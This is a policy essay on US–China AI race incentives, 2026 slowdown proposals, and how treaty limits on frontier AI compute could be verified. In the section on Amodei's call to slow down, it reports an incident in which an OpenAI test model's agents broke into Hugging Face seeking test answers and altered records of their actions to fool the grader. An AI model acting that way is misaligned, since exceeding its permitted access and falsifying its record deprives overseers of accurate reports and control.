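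*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams.

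When two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader's safety is limited in this way:

1. The leader chooses s. To overtake it, the other team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ.
2. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s.
3. The second team stays behind only if (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means that s can be no more than Δ/e.

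With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If each side considered losing as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1), the chance would be 70 percent.

This gives some support to the argument that chip controls make the world safer by lengthening the American lead. But controls can also increase enmity. If they raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the level of safety the leader could maintain would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. The paper also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, which is a reason for the two governments to be cautious about what they share in an AI dialogue.

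A newer model, from researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, is about whether to race at all. According to The New Indian Express, the result depends on the gap between the two countries, the advantage of winning, how harmful losing control would be, and how sure the countries are that the prize exists. In some cases both pause, and in others both race. In a case the researchers call "Trust", both would like to pause but each fears that the other won't. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the other country races to catch up.

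Many Americans fear subversion by China. In the model, subversion ends when the country that is behind comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, but not when its chip supply is cut. If that is right, persuading Beijing of the danger matters more than chip controls. However, the two models address different questions, and chip controls could give the leader more room to be careful without making its rival any more willing to stop.

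Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman are more optimistic. In their example in *The Manhattan Trap*, a government needs only a one in nine chance that its rival will hold back, compared with one in two in the 20 percent case above. Much of the difference comes from the loss they assign to being left behind. They set that loss at 1, and the loss from racing when the rival would have held back at 8. In the 20 percent case, both losses are 40. A government that thinks a rival's victory would threaten its survival will demand far more assurance than *The Manhattan Trap* suggests.

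None of these models can estimate q or how large the advantage of winning would be. They are more useful for identifying which assumptions people disagree about. Trump and Bessent talk as if the advantage were nearly unlimited, the assumption that leaves the least room for a deal.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

At the Geneva talks in 2024, the American delegation's view was close to that of the government in the example that puts the risk at 20 percent. The Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI, so its view was close to that of the government that puts the risk at 2 percent. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said the Chinese were less convinced than Americans that human-level AI was coming, so the extreme risks seemed abstract to them.

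Beijing's suspicion that American limits are "a trap" makes sense from its position. An equal limit would preserve the American lead, and the United States was proposing it while restricting China's access to chips. American officials worry instead that an agreement would favor China. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, Chinese negotiators often win concessions by pointing out that their country is behind. Washington now believes that agreements on China's entry into the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity put American companies at a disadvantage.

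The Trump administration at first had little interest in continuing the talks, but that changed after Mythos. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, officials from both countries quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. China confirmed the plan in a one-page statement with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

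Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a working channel between the United States and China, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for passing them on. The channel would also need technical staff. Triolo thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger for using it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested cases of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

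The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release at the November round. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they promised greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but announced no major breakthrough. Their understanding on human control of military decisions did not appear in any written statement, VOA reported.

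By early December the two governments had agreed to talk about frontier AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not agreed to limit the size of training runs, the pace of development or the release of models, and the United States had not offered to relax its chip controls in return for anything.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China would allow. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the worked example, this situation is bad for an agreement because the leader may think it will win while the other side still sees a reason to race.

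The channel could still do more than its modest terms suggest. If the KU Leuven model is right, the most important factor is how dangerous each government thinks frontier AI is, and reports of real accidents are probably more persuasive than another delegation's warnings. But both sides would have to be willing to report embarrassing failures to a rival.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

The strongest pressure for a slowdown came from people who build frontier AI. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down.

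Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build its successors. The second was an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's ability to exploit software flaws. The model's agents, nearly 700 of them according to VOA, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently expecting to find answers to the test there. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, they then altered the records of their actions to fool the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet.

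He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. Now there was plenty to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
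3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

For the last step, according to The New Indian Express, he described four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third was a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modelled on the SALT agreements.

The bottom level looks like the limits that leading powers have usually accepted. Neither government would give up much by agreeing not to let AI help make biological weapons, which both have already renounced. Each higher level would require them to give up more of what they are competing for.

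Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Musk replied only, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei discusses American legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wants talks with China while the United States maintains its export controls. The United States would then be asking China to help slow the AI race while still restricting China's supplies.

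The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the September proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance, according to a quotation in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In Shenzhen, Xi proposed cooperating on AI risks, which shows that Beijing is willing to discuss safety. But China could cooperate on risks without accepting any cap on the AI it builds.

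### Objections to a slowdown

Many Americans think the country leading in AI should keep going. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said in August that even government testing before release would be disastrous. He compared it to queuing at a vehicle licensing office and predicted that "China's gonna win if we do this", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

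Amodei accepts part of this argument. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he wants tighter chip controls and better protection against the theft and copying of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He answers Sacks that the United States can give up some of its lead. How much it can give up depends on the size of the lead. American companies could take an extra year without any agreement if China is two years behind, but not if it is six months behind. In that case, a slowdown long enough to help would need China to join.

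China might also cheat. SALT limited missile launchers, which satellites can count, but The New Indian Express argues that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. This is a serious problem for the speed limit on self-improvement in particular. It is less of a problem for a government that already thinks racing is too dangerous, because that government has little wish to cheat and mainly needs to know that its rival isn't racing.

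The suspicion that limits would protect the leading companies is older than the pacing proposals. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders sincerely believed what they said, though sincere people can still propose rules that help their own business. The American Conservative argues that newcomers would struggle to pay for compliance, and notes that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which a start-up could not afford.

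Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed pacing AI development but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of companies. Both concerns are good reasons for governments to set the limits, but neither implies that the danger is small. A treaty that limited only the largest training runs would mostly restrict the established companies.

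Other critics think pacing is too weak. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's safety practices are still badly inadequate, so it gains too little by racing to set an example. Both would put q well above the figure implied by Amodei's claim that careful choices can make the risks very small. Under the payoffs in the worked example, Amodei's position is consistent only if the risk is high now and a slowdown could reduce it.

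### Industry and public opinion

American companies want different policies from their government. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Huang has repeatedly argued that this would benefit the United States. The leading model developers say they want to slow down, though Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his first proposal. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposes an industry-wide slowdown. He says companies already have good reasons to make their systems safe, and that Meta delayed an AI agent over safety concerns without asking its rivals to do the same.

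Congress has pushed hardest for tougher competition with China. The House passed a bill to extend export controls to rented chips, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales. Senators who want to check individual sales would probably be reluctant to approve a treaty that depended on Chinese compliance. But some members want to restrain American companies. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

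Krueger sees a growing public mandate for action, but he campaigns for a moratorium, and voters who are concerned about AI may not accept a limit that might let China catch up. Trump also has easier ways to show results from his meetings with Xi. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen said that after Republican losses in the November midterm elections, a deal to sell more farm products to China would help Trump in agricultural states. Chen thought the two governments might start with such trade because AI and chips are much more contentious.

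Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, so an uneasy public has fewer ways to change their policy. Chinese companies want more compute, and some fear that Washington will restrict Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, according to Singh. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. Such companies have an obvious interest in an agreement that loosens chip controls, but very little in one that caps training and keeps the controls.

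## How limits on frontier AI could be checked

How hard it is to check a limit on frontier AI depends on what the limit forbids. A cap on training compute, a ban on training beyond a certain capability level and a condition on deployment each leave different evidence.

### What inspectors would need to establish

To check a cap on training compute, inspectors need to know how many advanced chips a country has, where they are and what they have been used for, but they do not need to see the finished model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into two tasks. The first is to confirm that the computing a state declares produced the models the state says it did. The second is to confirm that no undeclared computing took place, either in unexplained hours at known data centres or at hidden ones. A state that wants to cheat will look for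 the weakest check, so close monitoring of declared sites achieves little if the state can hide a large data centre.

Inspectors can learn much less about a model's capability from chip counts, because a better training method can get more out of the same chips. They would have to test the model itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name three difficulties with this: making sure the developer hands over the right model, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and having tests that measure what matters. A test may also detect a violation too late to prevent it, because a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it.

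Inspectors could follow a model's progress during training if they had a suitable measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts the logarithm of perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8.

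Pachocki acknowledged, according to Mint's *Explained*, that companies use different test data and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have let through most of the company's progress in that period.

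A condition on deployment is easier to check in some respects, because a company that sells a model has to let people use it, so inspectors could buy access and run their own tests. But Baker and colleagues note that this would not reveal private uses, such as cyberattacks or internal research, and that a dishonest company might recognise the inspectors' questions and handle them differently. Inspectors would also need proof that the model in use is the one they tested.

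Under domestic rules, Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, and they require some companies to pass a security assessment before launching a public AI service, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But these rules apply to companies that serve the public, so they might not cover a model that a lab kept for its own use.

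### From chips to training compute

Negotiators would probably state a compute cap in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in training a model. The total is

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. At the precision often used for training, an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend some time waiting for data, so assume the company gets 40 percent of that speed.

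1. At full speed, 10,000 chips perform 10¹⁹ operations a second.
2. At 40 percent utilisation, they perform 4 × 10¹⁸.
3. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days.
4. The run therefore uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring those from 10²² FLOP. The run in the example is 35 times the proposed limit. For comparison, Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5.

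Other proposals are far more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four that set a ceiling: one at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each ceiling, assuming the same speed and utilisation as before. The last column draws on the paper's account of what an outsider could see.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ | How visible the site is |
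|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Usually visible to satellites |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years | Hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |

A stricter cap is much harder to verify. Breaking the 10²⁷ ceiling within a year would take close to 100,000 H100s or the equivalent, which would be difficult to hide. A cluster of 1,000 could break the 10²⁴ ceiling in a month without looking unusual from above. Scher and colleagues try to deal with this by requiring states to put any group of more than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach well beyond the largest AI companies.

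### Six ways to check

The table summarises the main methods. Most of them work best for checking a compute cap, but whistleblowers and inspectors could also help check compliance with the other two kinds of rule.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What a rival learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips through the supply chain | New chips and where they go | Smuggled chips and untraced older stock | How much compute the country has | Company records exist, but no international register |
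| Satellite images and power use | Large data centres | Small or concealed sites, and what the chips are doing | Little that it could not find out anyway | Available now |
| On-site inspection | Missing chips, extra chips and tampering | Sites that the state keeps secret | A site's layout and security, and much more if inspectors enter the lab | Available now, with permission |
| Records of computing work | Hours that no declared job explains | Convincing false records | How a developer works, and possibly its code and data | Logs exist, but secure ways to check them need development |
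| Devices in or beside chips | Large training runs on monitored chips | Chips without the device, or with one that someone has altered | Little if the device is secure, a great deal if it is not | Mostly years away |
| Protected whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Projects with a small, loyal staff | Anything the informant knows | Available now, but of uncertain value |

### Finding the chips

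Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, because very few companies can make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a small number of plants could count new chips and follow each one to a registered data centre. They would also need access to Chinese plants, since China is building its own supply.

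Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that size would be ten times as large as the largest one in the table of training times, so a supply-chain count alone could not rule out a serious violation.

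Smuggling makes the count less reliable. According to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*, Donald Trump ordered a crackdown in November 2026 on companies suspected of illegally sending Nvidia chips to China, the third time that year he had authorised such action. A treaty register would start with any gaps left by such shipments. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states might also stockpile chips before an agreement took effect, or refuse to declare those in military data centres.

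Satellites can help find data centres that the records miss, but only those above a certain size. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and gives off so much heat that it usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A data centre a tenth of that size can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or supermarket. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

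Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres and cryptocurrency mines both draw steady power day and night. Even at a known computing centre, power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state made some effort to hide them, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

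### Finding out what the chips did

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres almost at once. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests inspections like those under the START nuclear treaties. Inspectors would count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. These checks would show that the chips were still there but not what they were computing.

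To show that no forbidden training run had taken place, a data centre's operators could keep a log of every job. Inspectors would rerun parts of some jobs to see whether the declared code and data gave the declared result. They would then add up the computing hours and check that those left unexplained were too few for a forbidden training run.

How accurate the checks would have to be depends on the cap. The cluster in the worked example performs 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. If inspectors could account for only 97 percent of that work, the remaining 3 percent, just over 10²⁴ operations, would be enough to break the strictest proposed cap. The cluster could not break a cap of 10²⁷ in that time even if every job were secret. Baker and colleagues warn that sampling methods may fail to distinguish small violations from statistical noise, which makes a strict cap harder to check at known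 sites too.

Rerunning a job also requires the developer's code and data. Each side would want the job rerun on computers it trusted not to leak anything, and Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre trusted by both sides as "a tall order".

Monitoring devices could reduce the need to hand over code. H100 chips already have counters that record how many operations they perform, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and Ansari thinks a determined state could easily manipulate them. Leading chip companies would take between 18 months and four years to develop secure meters, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and the meters would take another four years to spread widely enough. If work had started at the end of 2026, inspectors could not have relied on them before 2032.

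Devices outside the chip might be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Another device would record all the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design. Software that recognises AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic has reached 95 percent accuracy with cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it.

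Limiting the connections between chips may be the most promising approach for rivals who want to protect their secrets. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while a finished model can answer users with very little. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely but restrict the data going in and out of the group. The group could still run a model but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would not have to read any code, and engineers could probably impose the limit with small changes to existing equipment. The main weakness of this approach is that researchers are learning to train models over slower connections.

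### What insiders could reveal

A whistleblower might report a hidden data centre that satellites had missed or reveal that a company's records were false. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received $83 million after helping to bring about a $415 million settlement in 2016.

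That programme works inside one country, where the government wants to hear about violations. An AI treaty would need people to report their own government to a foreign power, which many would consider treason. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular private interviews with inspectors, which would give staff a chance to speak even if the state blocked other ways of making contact. Baker and colleagues think the chance of someone reporting a violation would depend on how many people knew about it and how loyal they were. Inspectors would therefore have better prospects when a project needs hundreds of specialists than when it needs only a few.

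### Why a fixed limit would age

A compute cap is meant to limit how capable AI models become, but it limits only the compute used to train them. As training methods improve, a developer can build a more capable model with the same amount of compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects several estimates of how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI found that this compute halved about every eight months, a factor of nearly three a year. Two other estimates were factors of three and four a year, and Barnett gives a much wider range of 3 to 60.

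More efficient training methods could undermine the monitoring rule proposed by Scher and colleagues. By the earlier calculation, performing 10²⁴ operations in 100 days takes about 290 H100s. If methods became three times more efficient each year, 16 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time after a little over two and a half years. If they became 60 times more efficient each year, this would happen in less than nine months. A developer could then use a cluster small enough to escape monitoring to train the kind of model the treaty was meant to prevent.

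Clusters are also growing. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. At that rate, the largest site would reach a cap set at ten times today's largest capacity in just under two years. By then, better methods would allow more capable models under the same cap.

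Recent progress may be faster than these estimates suggest. OpenAI's pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) began to improve much faster in 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The company attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to AI doing the research. Mowshowitz quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as saying in a personal capacity that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it.

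OpenAI's curve can't be converted directly into a new threshold, because it reflects both better methods and larger computers. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may be an artefact of how the company measured it. But if the acceleration is real, a treaty that lowered its cap on a schedule based on the previous three years would probably have lowered it too slowly in 2026.

Governments could try to slow this ageing by restricting research into more efficient training. Barnett thinks a limit would not last more than a few months without such restrictions. Inspectors could review the methods used in large training runs, but they could not see experiments on small secret clusters, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges. They could also interview researchers, since relatively few people can advance the frontier. Interviews would stop working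 once AI systems could do the research themselves.

Developers can also spread training across many small sites, although Rahman finds that this becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows.

Models that already exist are hard to control because anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can copy them. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A state that promised to delete a dangerous model could not prove that it had destroyed every copy. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it might take only a few, so Barnett argues that preventing the training is much easier than controlling the model afterwards.

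Developers now use a great deal of compute after initial training, both to train models further on particular skills and to let them reason for longer before answering. When companies adopted these techniques, capabilities began improving faster on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined. A cap on initial training would not cover this later compute, so Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on later training. They would still allow people to run existing models, which they assume are not yet dangerous enough to need controlling.

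### Comparison with missile inspection

Missile inspectors mostly counted and measured objects, as they did at factory exits under the INF Treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes similar checks under the first START treaty. Knowing how many missiles left a plant did not enable inspectors to build one, but an inspector who copied an AI model's weights would have the model itself.

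Whether AI inspection exposes more than missile inspection depends on how close inspectors get to the weights and code. Counting chips and filming server halls would probably expose about as much as missile inspection did, though some of the chips might be used for intelligence work. Reading a developer's code or rerunning its training jobs would expose much more. Testing a finished model would fall between the two, and special hardware could in principle let inspectors run an agreed test without seeing the weights. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect the weights from a determined state.

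AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes the most intrusive checks. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to internal messages, code and computing records. They could enforce quite detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own, without waiting for new technology. The article concedes that this would reveal trade secrets but argues that it would make little difference, because employees already move between companies and foreign spies already steal a great deal.

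Governments still act as if they have secrets to protect. Days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The United States also opposed inspections for biological weapons partly because of concerns about proprietary information, according to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues. A rival whose inspector could read everything as it happened would also learn more, and sooner, than it would from occasional theft.

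As evidence, the article cites the fact that Russian and American inspectors once counted each other's warheads by hand. This shows that enemies can accept inspectors at their most sensitive sites, but those inspectors did not have access to the warhead designs.

### Could governments accept it?

Several research groups think that verification is feasible if governments prepare for it. Scher and Thiergart believe that states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even at short notice, if they were willing to allow physical access where technology is missing. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install purpose-built devices and create a data centre that both sides had checked. Baker and colleagues found a plausible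 answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the hardware methods until much more research is done.

Some of these researchers want such agreements. Scher, Thiergart, Barnett and Rahman did this work at MIRI, which favours halting progress towards superintelligence. But they are frank about the weaknesses, and Barnett mainly argues that verification is getting harder.

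Chatham House, a British foreign affairs institute, is much more pessimistic. It argues that China cannot accept a treaty that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. On this view, serious international rules may come only after a crisis.

The objection about access is convincing against a limit on capability and against inspectors inside companies. It is weaker against a high cap on compute, which governments could check mainly with chip records, satellites and visits to data centres. But a high cap restrains developers least, and in a few years it might allow models it was meant to prevent. The two governments may therefore have to choose between a limit they can check without exposing much and one that does more to reduce the danger.

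Better monitoring would not answer the objection about American incentives. Domestic regulation would be enough to deal with the risks from American companies, but it would not protect Americans from an accident with a Chinese model.

Frontier AI development may be easier to verify than autonomous weapons, a narrower military application, even though the leading powers have more to lose by limiting it. The largest training runs take place at fixed industrial sites, whereas Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices such as weapons.

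Chip production is concentrated enough to monitor, but that may not last. Ansari finds that the verification methods most useful for a treaty are also the least developed, and that building and spreading them could take about as long as this concentration lasts. The Institute for Progress recommended in August 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In mid-November, even the incident channel the two governments had agreed on in September was not yet working, according to VOA.

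## Which treaty terms could change the incentives

The terms of a treaty affect what each country gives up by joining and what it faces if it stays out, though negotiators can do little about how highly the United States and China value frontier AI. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their proposal includes a draft text of fifteen articles, so it covers most of the questions a drafter would face.

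The researchers acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking the exposure of secrets, and hurting industry and financial markets. They wrote in 2025 that the political will for the agreement did not exist, and Scher and colleagues repeated this in the version they published in July 2026.

### How much to cover

A narrow limit requires less of each country, but developers can get around it more easily. Because better methods would undermine a cap on training compute alone, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. An international technical body would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring.

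Several exceptions reduce what the two countries would lose. Companies could keep running the models they already have, and researchers could still work on specific applications such as drug discovery. The technical body could approve larger training runs for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars.

The research ban would reach universities and chip designers as well as AI companies, and compliance is hard to check. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but millions of other people know the basics of AI. In the August talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called verification of the ban one of the plan's weak points.

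Without the research ban, states could accept the treaty more easily, but they would have to keep lowering the cap. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower it at once in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

### Who has to join and who decides

The draft does not specify which states must ratify it before it enters into force. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, every state that negotiated the treaty would have to consent, so any of them could delay it. Requiring ratification by only the United States and China, and perhaps a few others, would make more sense. Neither country would then be bound by the treaty while the other was still deciding whether to ratify.

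Each additional state whose ratification is required makes a treaty less likely to enter into force. If each required state has an independent 90 percent chance of ratifying, a treaty that requires two of them has an 81 percent chance of entering into force. With ten the chance is 35 percent, and with 44, the number required by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, it is about 1 percent.

Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but China does not recognize it as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it already admits international nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips.

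The United States and China would be the only initial members of the agreement's governing council, and each would have a veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version for the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a fifteen-member council that decides most questions by majority, so the other members could outvote both countries.

The leading powers would find the two-member council easier to accept. But both members would have to agree before inspectors could visit a suspected secret site, so either country could block a visit to its own territory. The Soviet Union's veto in the Security Council weakened the Biological Weapons Convention in the same way. The draft partly makes up for this with permanent monitoring at declared data centres, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both governments.

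Other countries would have less say, because amendments would take effect once the United States and China agreed on them. In the companion version, any party could block an amendment.

### The leader and the follower

The draft sets the same cap for both countries, but American companies could keep using models they had trained above the cap before the treaty, while Chinese companies could not train new ones to match. The cap would therefore preserve the American lead, as Beijing fears, but Washington would lose the chance to extend it.

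The further ahead Washington believes it is, the more it would expect to lose from a binding agreement. In September 2026, Trump said the US was at least a year ahead, and perhaps two, according to CBS News. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes a lead of about seven months.

Negotiators could try unequal caps, as in the Washington Naval Treaty, but these are hard to defend at home. After SALT I let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers, Congress asked the president not to accept lower limits for the United States in a future treaty. It might be easier to set equal caps and compensate each side in other ways. China could open its data centres to inspectors first or guarantee supplies of critical minerals, and the United States could relax its chip controls.

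### Rewards for joining

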